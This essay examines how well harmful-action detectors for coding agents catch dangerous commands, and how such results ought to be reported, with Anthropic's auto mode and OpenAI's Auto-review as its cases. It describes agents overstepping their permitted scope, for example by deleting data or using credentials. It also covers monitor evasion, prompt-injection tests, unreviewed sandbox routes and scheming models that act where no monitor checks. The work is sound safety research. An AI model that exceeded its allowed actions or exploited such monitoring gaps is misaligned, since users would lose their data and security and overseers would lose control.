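Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the two tests use different workloads. Anthropic's figure covers accidental overstepping in ordinary work, while their benchmark deliberately puts permitted and forbidden targets side by side. (They describe the 17% as measured on production traffic, but it comes from 52 curated actions that somebody had noticed.)

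The 17% is more comparable to the 70.3% than to the 81.0%, which includes edits that no classifier judged. The gap is still far too large to be chance. The false-positive rates (FPRs) support the explanation of Ji and colleagues. The classifier blocked 31.9% of harmless actions in their test, compared with 0.4% in Anthropic's, as one would expect if the cases were harder to tell apart. If it had simply been more lenient in their test, it would have blocked a smaller share of harmless actions than in Anthropic's.

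A customer's miss rate depends on the mix of harmful actions that reach the classifier. If a tenth of them resemble those in Ji and colleagues' test and the rest resemble Anthropic's 52, the classifier misses about 23%. If the split is even, it misses about 44%. Neither company's customers know their mix, so a release report should give both kinds of result and describe the requests each is based on.

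### Actions inside the Codex sandbox

Codex has a much larger unreviewed area, which OpenAI discloses. In the illustrative snapshot, 9,280 of 10,000 actions ran inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check them. OpenAI relies on the sandbox to limit what these actions can reach. By default, Codex can read files, edit within a specified folder and run local commands, but it has no network access.

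The local machine enforces these limits regardless of the model's output. A reviewer built on a language model can be wrong or misled, and Trębacz and colleagues don't expect such systems to provide deterministic guarantees. They also worry that users who are interrupted too often will switch to full access and lose the sandbox.

This division of labour is sensible, but an agent can still do harm inside the sandbox, for example by destroying uncommitted work in a folder it can edit. Auto-review is also not meant to protect against scheming, where a model strategically hides its intentions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that such a model could take actions within the sandbox that Auto-review does not check, and they recommend other monitoring for that risk, including monitoring of the model's reasoning.

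OpenAI hasn't published the rate of harmful actions inside the sandbox, so outsiders can't calculate Codex's end-to-end recall. Invented rates show how much recall depends on that figure. If one in 100 of the 720 reviewed actions were harmful, and one in 10,000 of the sandboxed ones, 89% of harmful actions would reach Auto-review. Applying its 90.3% recall on overeager actions gives an end-to-end recall of 80%. If one in 1,000 sandboxed actions were harmful instead, only 44% of harmful actions would reach Auto-review, and end-to-end recall would fall to 39%.

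A single end-to-end figure would be somewhat unfair to Codex, because it would count a lost scratch file the same as a leaked password, and the sandbox is meant to prevent the worse kind of harm. Reporting the harm found inside the sandbox separately, by severity, would be fairer.

### Kinds of harm missing from the test set

Now consider only the actions that reach the detector, and let w be the share of the harmful ones that belong to kinds missing from the test set. The detector might catch none of these or all of them, so its true recall lies between two limits:

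lower limit = (1 − w) × measured recall

upper limit = (1 − w) × measured recall + w

With a measured recall of 83% and w = 10%, true recall is between 75% and 85%, before any allowance for sampling error. Testing more actions of the kinds already covered wouldn't narrow that range. The developer has to add the missing kinds, or at least estimate w from labelled traffic.

A test set can also miss the difficult version of a harm it nominally includes. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, encountered this problem while building OverEager-Gen, a benchmark of harmless requests on which coding agents may do more than the user asked. In one scenario, a user asks for a folder to be tidied, and the folder contains the only copy of some production credentials. The researchers wrote 76 scenarios, each in two versions that differed only in a short statement of what the user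 had permitted.

When Claude Code ran on GLM-4.6, removing that statement raised the share of runs with overeager behaviour from 0.0% to 17.1%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share rose from 3.9% to 15.8%. The 17.1% figure is unrelated to auto mode's 17%. Qu and colleagues explain that the benchmark was meant to measure how well an agent infers the limits of its task, and an agent given a written scope follows the text instead.

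The agents ran with permission checks turned off, so the result isn't a miss rate for any detector. It still matters to anyone who uses an agent to generate test cases, because prompts with a written scope would produce few overeager actions. Those few might also be easier for the detector to judge, since it reads the user's messages, which would state the limits, but nobody has tested whether they are.

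The 17.1-point rise is also a high estimate. Qu and colleagues selected the 76 scenarios by hand and say these scenarios show the effect on a sensitive group. In their larger benchmark, which varied four other features at the same time, the effect for GLM-4.6 was 2.6 points. A detector's developer should test it on prompts with and without a stated scope and report recall for each.

Sonnet 4.6's behavior also depended on the coding agent it ran in. On the 500 scenarios of the larger benchmark, it was overeager in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, which tends to ask before continuing. Test cases collected from one agent may therefore differ from the actions the same model attempts in another.

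#### Harm that the model would have refused anyway

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that monitors for harmful chat requests do worst on the requests a model would answer, which is where they are most needed. Karne took 647 harmful requests, each in three wordings, and sampled eight responses to each from Gemma-4-31B to see which requests it would answer. Karne then ran seven monitors on the same requests, with each monitor set to flag 1% of ordinary requests.

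The model answered 340 of the 647 requests at least once in the wording it answered most often. Every monitor had higher recall on refused requests than on answered ones, by a factor of 1.1 to 6.4. Llama Guard 3 had the largest gap, catching 26% of the refused requests and 4% of the answered ones.

Flagging a harmful request adds no protection if the model would have refused it anyway. Qwen3Guard flagged 40% of all the requests in this wording. If its misses had been unrelated to the model's failures to refuse, it would have caught about 136 of the 340 requests the model answered, but it caught only about 88. Adding a second monitor barely helped at the same overall false-positive rate, because the monitors tended to miss the same requests. Training helped much more. After Karne trained Qwen3Guard on varied wordings of both harmful and harmless requests, its recall rose from 24% to 89% on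 answered requests it hadn't seen in training.

For a harmful-action detector, the counterpart of an answered request is an action the agent attempts. Anthropic's 52 overeager actions qualify because Claude attempted every one. Synthetic attacks that the agent would never carry out don't qualify, and a test set full of them could overstate the protection the detector adds. The size of that overstatement is unknown because Karne studied single English chat messages, not agent actions.

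#### Apollo Research's held-out attacks

Apollo Research's test of auto mode also used synthetic attacks, but inserted them into real coding sessions. The two-week test covered broad failures, data exfiltration and safety-related threats. Apollo gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic never had access to.

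Testing on held-out attacks shows whether the improvement extends beyond the examples the developer worked from. But the published drop in the miss rate, from 12% to 7%, covers both held-out and shared attacks. If the old version had missed 12% of the held-out attacks, the new one would still miss about 8%, counting both the misses it fixed and the few it added.

As Anthropic warns, the 7% doesn't describe real traffic, where the rate could be higher or lower. Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses, which makes them harder than typical cases. But because the attacks are malicious, they may also be easier to recognise than a well-meant command that goes slightly too far.

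### Gaps to disclose

A confidence interval doesn't account for differences between the test cases and real use, so a release report should disclose the following gaps even if its intervals are narrow.

- **Unseen routes.** The report should list the actions that run without review, with their share of traffic and any harm found among them. The test also has to record these routes. Qu and colleagues logged the agents' internal file tools separately, because a recorder that watched only the command line would have missed them. If a test contains only reviewed actions, the interval for recall is the same whether 1% or 50% of the harm bypasses the detector.

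- **Untested categories.** For every kind of harm that the policy names, the report should give the number of test cases, including the zeros. Ji and colleagues, for example, tested only overstepping, and no prompt injection or data theft. Long sessions can be a category of their own: Anthropic warns that the classifier may lose a limit the user stated earlier when Claude Code condenses the conversation. An interval for the pooled recall can't fill an empty category. With no cases, the interval for that category runs from 0% to 100%.

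- **Languages and tools.** Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI breaks down its published detector results by language, although a detector that looks for consent in the user's words could easily do worse in some languages than in others. Tools can differ as well. Trajectory Labs tested Claude Code and Codex with its own browser integration, so its results leave out the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. Adding English cases or command-line cases gives a narrower interval for English or for the command line only.

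- **Synthetic data.** The report should state how many cases are synthetic, what generated them, and which ones the developer discarded. Generating cases is cheap, so the interval can be made as narrow as anyone likes. At a miss rate of 5.7%, 100,000 independent cases would give an interval only 0.3 points wide. That is the uncertainty about other cases from the same generator, and it doesn't include the difference between those cases and what real agents do.

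- **Deliberate evasion.** OpenAI's human and automated testers found cases in which Auto-review could be misled into approving commands. A report can disclose such findings, along with who attacked the detector, for how long and with what access, without publishing the attacks. An interval assumes that cases turn up at random, but an attacker looks for the ones that work and repeats them. The attacker's success rate can therefore be far above the upper end of the interval.

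- **User settings.** In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that allows some shell commands without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Auto mode sets the broadest rules aside, but Anthropic concedes that its list of them will "inevitably be incomplete". Until version 2.1.236, for instance, one type of rule stayed in force that should have been set aside. In Codex, OpenAI warns that broad rules often erase the boundary Auto-review is meant to guard, and if a user turns approval requests off, Auto-review has nothing to review. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes an internal set-up that permits only sandboxed modes, whereas customers can choose full access. An interval measured under one configuration can't be widened to cover the others, because the test has no data on them.

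- **Changes of model or policy.** Anthropic's March figures come from a classifier running on Sonnet 4.6. The default is now Sonnet 5, but some sessions use another model, so two customers with the same version of Claude Code may have different detectors. The policy changes as well. Before version 2.1.203, the classifier blocked every direct push to a repository's default branch, and since version 2.1.211 it has allowed such pushes unless their content breaks another rule. The same test case could thus be a correct block in one version and a false alarm in another. An interval doesn't widen when the detector changes. The old one looks as precise as ever until somebody runs the test again.

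## Making and reporting the release decision

Suppose a detector misses one of 20 harmful actions in a test, so its observed false-negative rate (FNR) is 5%. A detector with a true FNR of 10% would do at least this well in 39% of such tests. The developer may well accept the 5% anyway, because it is easy to find reasons to accept a result once it is known. A developer can avoid both problems by writing down a release rule before the test and applying it to the upper bound on the FNR. For example, the rule could be to release the detector if the one-sided 95% upper bound on its FNR is at most 5% and its false-positive rate (FPR) is at most 1%. Without the FPR condition, a detector that blocks everything would pass.

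Under this rule, a detector with a true FNR above 5% has less than a 5% chance of release, provided the cases are independent draws from the right population. No detector can pass with only 20 cases, because even catching all 20 gives an upper bound of 13.9% on the FNR.

*Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (2026) tested a small language model whose proposals an external layer could release or hold back. The researchers sealed a release criterion that used one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson bounds, then amended it after an independent review, before they had built the benchmark or collected any data. They also stated that the resulting rate of false releases would apply to the benchmark's own tasks and shouldn't be read as a deployment rate.

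### How many harmful cases the rule requires

With n harmful cases and c misses, the upper bound is at most 5% exactly when c or fewer misses would have a probability of at most 5% at a true FNR of 5%:

Σ C(n, x) × 0.05^x × 0.95^(n − x) ≤ 0.05, summed over x from 0 to c

With no misses, this reduces to 0.95^n ≤ 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4, so the developer needs 59 cases. With one miss, the sum is 0.95^n + n × 0.05 × 0.95^(n − 1), which is 5.2% at 92 cases and just under 5% at 93. With two misses, the developer needs 124 cases.

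The rule protects users from bad detectors but also rejects many good ones. The last two columns show how often a detector would pass if its true FNR were 2% or 1%.

| Harmful cases | Misses allowed | Passes if true FNR is 2% | Passes if true FNR is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 30% | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 44% | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 55% | 87% |
| 153 | 3 | 63% | 93% |
| 234 | 6 | 81% | 99% |

A detector with a true FNR of 2% is well inside the limit, but it has a 70% chance of failing the 59-case test because a single miss fails it. It would need a test with about 234 harmful cases to have an 80% chance of passing. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, finding that many takes about 2.3 million actions, even if somebody notices every harmful one. Anthropic's 52 overeager actions were too few to satisfy the rule even if auto mode had caught them all. Auto mode missed 9, so it would have failed any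 limit below 28.3%.

Stricter limits soon require more unsafe examples than a developer can collect. Kaur calculates how often a model with a given rate of harmful output would produce none on public red-team benchmarks. At a true rate of one in 1,000, a model would produce no harmful output on the 520 prompts of AdvBench 59% of the time, and reducing that chance to below 5% would take about 3,000 prompts. A developer who needs a limit of 0.1% won't have enough real harmful actions to show that the detector meets it. The sensible response is to restrict what the detector decides, because loosening the limit to fit the available cases defeats the purpose of having a limit.

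Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) worked through the same planning problem in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*. They built AI scanners that check transcripts of agents' test runs for flaws in the test, such as an answer left where the agent could find it. A reviewer who never overlooks a flaw must find none in 59 transcripts to rule out a flaw rate of 5%. If the reviewer recognises only half of the flaws, a 5% rate looks like 2.5%, and the requirement rises to 119. They planned on about 75 transcripts for human reviewers, who they assumed would catch 80% of flaws. (They also give 99 and 199 transcripts for a limit of 2.5%, but those numbers fit a limit of 3%, and 2.5% needs 119 and 239.) The same adjustment applies to a developer who samples allowed actions for missed harm, since the labellers will overlook some of it.

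Measuring a scanner's recall was the most demanding part. Mohl and colleagues aimed for about 100 verified flaws, enough to give a scanner with 85% recall a lower limit near 78%. If a tenth of the transcripts had flaws, people would have to read about 1,000 transcripts to find that many. Mohl and colleagues over-sampled the transcripts that the scanners flagged but still fell short, with between 10 and 62 verified flaws of each type. For failures of the agent's tools, where they had 10, one scanner's estimated recall was 74%, with an interval of 42% to 100%. They reported the shortfall and the wide intervals, and developers should do the same. A release rule should also state what happens if developers find fewer cases than planned.

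### How a sound test goes wrong

A developer who has seen the test scores can get 100% recall from any detector by setting the threshold at the lowest score of a harmful case. The observed FNR of 0% is therefore not evidence that the detector works well. A new harmful action is equally likely to land in any of the 60 gaps around the 59 harmful test scores, so the expected FNR, which is the chance that it scores below all of them, is 1 in 60, or 1.7%.

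The upper bound still holds for this particular choice. The true FNR exceeds 5% only if none of the 59 test scores falls in the lowest-scoring 5% of harmful actions, which has a probability of 0.95^59, the same as before. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026) uses a similar idea for software that confirms a safety check during surgery. Its procedure starts at the strictest threshold, relaxes it step by step and stops at the first one that fails the statistical test.

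This works only because the developer follows a fixed rule and changes only the threshold. It doesn't cover using the test results to choose a model, a prompt or a separate threshold for each kind of action. For a detector without a numeric threshold, such as Claude Code's, each new wording of the instructions is in effect a new detector. Suppose a developer tries ten wordings, each with a true FNR of 5%. If their misses were independent, there would be a 39% chance that at least one caught all 59 test cases. In practice, the wordings would tend to miss the same actions, which lowers that chance by an amount nobody can work out afterwards. The usual remedy, which Anthropic apparently didn't use for auto mode's fast filter, is to tune on one set of cases and use a separate test set only once.

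Repeating the test until the detector passes has the same effect. With five fresh sets of 59 cases, a detector with a true FNR of 5% has a 22% chance of passing at least once.

Adding cases after a failure raises the chance of releasing a detector that should have failed. Suppose a developer tests 59 cases, finds a miss, extends the set to 93, finds another and extends it to 124. Each bound is correct for a test of that fixed size, but the whole procedure releases a detector with a true FNR of 5% about 9% of the time. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) states that the Clopper-Pearson bound requires the developer to fix both the detector and the number of cases before seeing any outcomes. A developer who wants three chances can plan for them by allowing a 1.67% chance of wrongly releasing the detector at each one, instead of 5%. The first test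 then needs 80 cases without a miss.

The same division works for several candidate detectors. According to *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026), the number of cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. For a 5% limit and no misses, ten candidates need 104 cases each, compared with 59 for one.

Whether subgroup results need a correction for multiple testing depends on the claim. If a developer tests ten categories of harm and announces that the detector passed in one of them, the chance of a false pass is again up to 39%. If release requires a pass in every category, no correction is necessary, since adding categories only makes release harder. *When accuracy hides risk* uses the second approach, judging each threshold by its worst group. At 90% confidence, every group needs at least 45 cases for a 5% limit and 230 for a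 1% limit, and a single group with too few cases blocks approval.

Requiring every category to pass can be too strict. A detector with a true FNR of 2% in each of five categories would pass all five 59-case tests about once in 400 attempts. A workable compromise is to set in advance a strict limit on the overall FNR and a looser one for each category.

New kinds of harm pose a further problem because nobody can list them beforehand. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) handles this by preregistering a maximum number of new types and dividing a 5% error budget among them. It assumes reviewers will find any type that occurs at least ten times in the sample. With at most ten new types and a sample of 100,000 (both invented numbers), finding no new types would rule out any that are more common than about 20 in 100,000. Rarer types could still be present, including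 severe ones.

### Acceptable compared with what

Statistics can show whether a detector meets a 5% limit, but they can't justify choosing 5%. Anthropic wrote in March that whether auto mode's 17% FNR is acceptable "depends on what you're comparing against".

Running Claude Code with all permission checks off is equivalent to an FNR of 100%. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for users who do this, and even the upper end of the interval for its FNR, 30%, supports that. The claim assumes that these users don't give the agent riskier work because they feel protected.

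The paid testers are the best available stand-in for a user who approves nearly every prompt. They let through 86% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode let through 11%. The testers' figure would have to be very far off to reverse the result.

Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every command carefully, but it gives no FNR for careful reviewers. If they missed 10% of overeager actions, their FNR would fall inside auto mode's interval of 8% to 30%, and 52 cases would be too few to tell which was better. Anthropic could give those 52 cases to reviewers with plenty of time and the full session, then compare their verdicts with auto mode's case by case.

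A default applies to all of these people. Suppose careful reviewers miss 5% of dangerous commands (an invented figure) and everyone else misses 86%, as the testers did. If auto mode misses 11%, making it the default reduces total missed commands unless more than about 93% of users are careful. But it more than doubles the misses for each careful reviewer who accepts the new default. This is a good argument for changing the default, making it easy to switch back, and telling careful reviewers plainly that they may be better off switching back.

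Some of the August figures suggest that careful reviewers are rare. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and users reject only 3% of permission prompts. Not every approval is careless, because most proposed commands are harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they seem willing to review when the question is worth their attention.

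### Making auto mode the default

Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview on 24 March 2026 and published the detailed results the next day. It made auto mode generally available on 10 July. On 7 August it announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August.

For the August decision, the question was whether auto mode is at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". Anthropic cited the tester study, the comparison of flagged sessions, Apollo Research's attacks and Trajectory Labs' prompt-injection test, and concluded that auto mode "matched or outperformed manual review" on every measure. But only the tester study and the flagged-session comparison include manual approval. Apollo compared two versions of the detector, and Trajectory Labs compared auto mode against Codex and against having no permission checks. Those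 two tests can help find weaknesses, but they can't show that auto mode is better than a person.

The tester study is therefore the main support for the decision, and it is fairly strong against this comparator. The August post doesn't give a new FNR for real overeager actions, the kind of harm on which auto mode had done worst in March. It also doesn't state what result would have stopped the change. Anthropic may have had such a criterion internally, but readers can't tell whether auto mode met a standard set in advance or Anthropic chose the standard after seeing the results.

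The post also gives even weaker evidence. Gusto, a customer, reported a denial in about 10% of its sessions. Anthropic calls this "evidence it's doing real work", but a denial rate doesn't measure recall. Anthropic also describes three internal incidents that auto mode prevented, including an attempt to kill processes on roughly two thousand pods (units of a computing cluster). These show that auto mode can catch serious harm, but Anthropic lists no comparable incidents that it missed.

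Anthropic let users who had pinned another default keep it. Enterprise, API and cloud platform customers had to opt in to the change, which gave administrators time to review it. Anthropic also advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves, which fits the evidence, since nobody has shown that auto mode matches careful review.

On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the same three plans the following week. It said the earlier testing had strengthened auto mode across its products, but there is no published data for the other apps. This is an important gap because an agent in a web browser sends messages and fills in forms, and few of its mistakes resemble a force-push. The safety check also reviews every action in the browser, whereas many file edits in Claude Code skip it. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions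 guide* mentions extensive testing with outside security experts but gives no miss rates. It advises people to watch closely when money, messages sent in their name or important files are at stake. Some actions, such as purchases and permanent deletions, are off limits in every mode, which reduces the possible damage whatever the detector's recall.

Anthropic then extended the default in Claude Code to interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and provider, starting with version 2.1.283. Organisations that use its HIPAA configuration, for health data, still start in manual mode. Unattended scripted runs also start in manual mode as of version 2.1.302. The same version lets customers choose which model runs the classifier, and a customer who uses that setting may have a detector with no published error rate.

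### What medical reporting standards add

Medicine has dealt with this reporting problem for much longer. STARD 2015, a 30-item checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy, includes the threshold and whether the researchers chose it in advance, as well as the intended sample size and how they arrived at it. It also lists a table of test results against the true condition, accuracy estimates with confidence intervals, and whether the people who judged the true condition knew the test result. All of these items apply directly to a detector, with its verdict as the test result and the label as the true condition.

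STARD's flow diagram would be especially useful. In a medical study, it tracks patients from eligibility to the final analysis and accounts for those who dropped out. For a detector, it would start with every action in the period and show how many did not go through the detector, how many became test cases and how many the developer discarded. STARD also calls for reporting how severe the disease was, because a test that recognises advanced cancer may miss early cancer. The counterpart for a detector is a breakdown of how serious and how obvious the harmful actions were. STARD's item on the time between the test and the definitive diagnosis matters less here, because a logged command, unlike a disease, does not change in the meantime.

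TRIPOD+AI is a 27-item checklist from 2024 for reporting clinical prediction models, including those built with machine learning. Its items include performance in key subgroups with confidence intervals, an assessment of calibration, and a statement on whether the data and code are available. Detector data is harder to share than data from most medical studies, because agent sessions contain private code and a published list of misses would help attackers. Instead of publishing the cases, a developer could let an outside tester hold them.

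The US Food and Drug Administration's 2007 guidance on reporting diagnostic test results covers cases where the true condition is unknown. Under this guidance, researchers who can compare a new test only with another imperfect test should report "positive percent agreement" rather than "sensitivity". A developer whose labels come from another language model is in the same position, and "flagged 90% of the actions the labelling model marked as harmful" would be more accurate than "90% recall".

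The guidance also warns against rechecking only the cases where the two tests disagree and then revising the results. OpenAI came close to this with Auto-review's missed prompt injections, although it did publish the unrevised figure of 90.2%.

Finally, the guidance advises against dropping unclear results from the calculation. Detectors also produce unclear results. For example, Claude Code denies an action if Anthropic's server gives no verdict on it. A report should count such cases separately, because a timeout that stops a deletion doesn't show that the detector judged the action correctly.

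### A one-page report

The following report is for an invented detector that missed 3 of 80 real harmful actions. The developer had decided in advance that the one-sided 95% upper bound on the FNR must be at most 10% for an opt-in release and at most 5% for release as the default. Intervals are two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson unless otherwise noted.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Detector | Version 3.2, with the model, prompt and policy frozen before the test |
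| Threshold | 0.3, chosen on separate tuning data |
| Harmful cases | 80 real actions from 80 sessions, one run each; two people labelled them without seeing the verdicts |
| Misses | 3 of 80 |
| FNR | 3.75% (0.8% to 10.6%); one-sided upper bound 9.4% |
| Recall | 96.25% (89.4% to 99.2%) |
| FPR | 60 of 12,000 harmless actions, 0.5% (0.38% to 0.64%) |
| Precision | About 9% if 1 reviewed action in 2,000 is harmful; 2% at 1 in 10,000 and 16% at 1 in 1,000 |
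| Unsafe-class Brier score | 0.06 (80 actions, 95% bootstrap interval 0.03 to 0.09) |
| Safe-class Brier score | 0.003 (12,000 actions, 0.0026 to 0.0034) |
| Coverage gaps | File reads and project edits, 71% of all actions, skip the detector; a random sample of 3,000 contained no harmful ones. No real prompt injections. English sessions only. Somebody had noticed all 80 harmful actions |
| Decision | Opt-in release; not the default |
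| Conditions | Isolated workspaces without production access; any use of credentials still requires the user's approval |
| Withdrawal | Suspend after one confirmed miss with irreversible damage outside the workspace, or after 5 misses in any batch of 20 newly confirmed harmful actions. Retest after any change of model, prompt or policy |

The results by category go underneath:

| Kind of harm | Misses | FNR | Recall |
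|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting or overwriting data | 1 of 34 | 2.9% (0.1% to 15.3%) | 97.1% (84.7% to 99.9%) |
| Using credentials without permission | 2 of 21 | 9.5% (1.2% to 30.4%) | 90.5% (69.6% to 98.8%) |
| Sending data outside | 0 of 17 | 0% (0% to 19.5%) | 100% (80.5% to 100%) |
| Weakening security settings | 0 of 8 | 0% (0% to 36.9%) | 100% (63.1% to 100%) |
| Prompt injection | 0 of 0 | No data (0% to 100%) | No data (0% to 100%) |

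The detector meets the limit for an opt-in release because the upper confidence bound on its false-negative rate (FNR) is 9.4%. To become the default with three misses, it would have needed 153 unsafe cases. The observed FNR of 3.75% would have met both limits.

Two of the three misses involved credentials, so the developer added a condition that sends credential actions to the user. It's fine to add a restriction after seeing the results if the published figures don't change. Removing the 21 credential cases from the calculation would be a mistake. That would leave 1 miss in 59 and a bound of 7.8%, which looks better only because the developer chose which category to drop after seeing where the misses were.

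The least reassuring result is the sample of 3,000 unreviewed actions. It contained no harmful actions, which puts the upper bound on the rate of harm among unreviewed actions at 0.1%. In a million actions, 710,000 skip the detector, and up to about 710 of those could be harmful. The other 290,000 would contain about 145 harmful actions at the expected prevalence, and the detector would catch about 140 of them. The system could therefore stop as little as 16% of all harmful actions. The developer can justify the release if the workspace limits the damage, which is why isolation is one of the conditions.

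The withdrawal triggers need error rates too. If the true FNR were 10%, the highest that the opt-in rule tolerates, a batch of 20 harmful actions would contain five or more misses about 4% of the time. If it were 30%, this would happen 76% of the time. Over ten batches at 10%, the chance of at least one false alarm grows to 36%. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) instead limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period. Its monitor for safety classifiers accumulates evidence that errors have become more frequent, with alarm thresholds chosen to allow up to a 30% chance of any false alarm over 19,000 items. In a check on streams without any change, 10 of 60 trials raised a false alarm.

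A trigger based on confirmed harm can also fail to fire, because people may never notice the detector's misses. After release, the developer should therefore rerun the fixed test cases regularly, which would reveal a change in the detector, and keep labelling a random sample of allowed actions, which could reveal a large change in the traffic.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI published

The table compares these items with what Anthropic published in March and August and what Trębacz and colleagues published about OpenAI's Auto-review in April.

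| Item | Anthropic, auto mode | OpenAI, Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Classifier model in March; Claude Code version for the July prompt-injection test | Reviewer model and reasoning level |
| Threshold or equivalent | Yes-or-no verdicts; explains how it tuned each stage | Approve-or-deny verdicts; code is open source |
| Criterion fixed before testing | None published | None published |
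| Number of harmful cases | Yes, except for Apollo's attacks | No |
| Number of misses | Only for the tester study | No |
| Recall or FNR | Yes | Yes |
| Confidence intervals | No | No |
| Results by category | By test set only | Partly |
| FPR | 0.4% | Only an approval rate on requests that users had approved |
| Precision at expected prevalence | No | No |
| Brier score | No, and not needed for yes-or-no verdicts | No, and not needed for yes-or-no verdicts |
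| Coverage gaps | Partly | Partly |
| Decision and reasons | Yes | Yes |
| Conditions of use | Yes | General cautions |
| Withdrawal triggers | None published | None published |

Anthropic published more of the information readers need to check its figures, while OpenAI was more explicit that its detector doesn't protect against scheming. Both companies monitor their detectors after release. Anthropic can also turn auto mode off from its servers, after which new sessions start in manual mode. Neither company has published what result would lead it to withdraw its detector.

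Several of the missing entries would take almost no work to add. The companies must already have the counts of cases and misses, and anyone with those can calculate an interval in seconds. Kaur likewise notes that upper bounds for clean red-team results require no data beyond what a laboratory already has. A criterion fixed in advance and a withdrawal trigger are harder to publish because they commit the company to act on a bad result.
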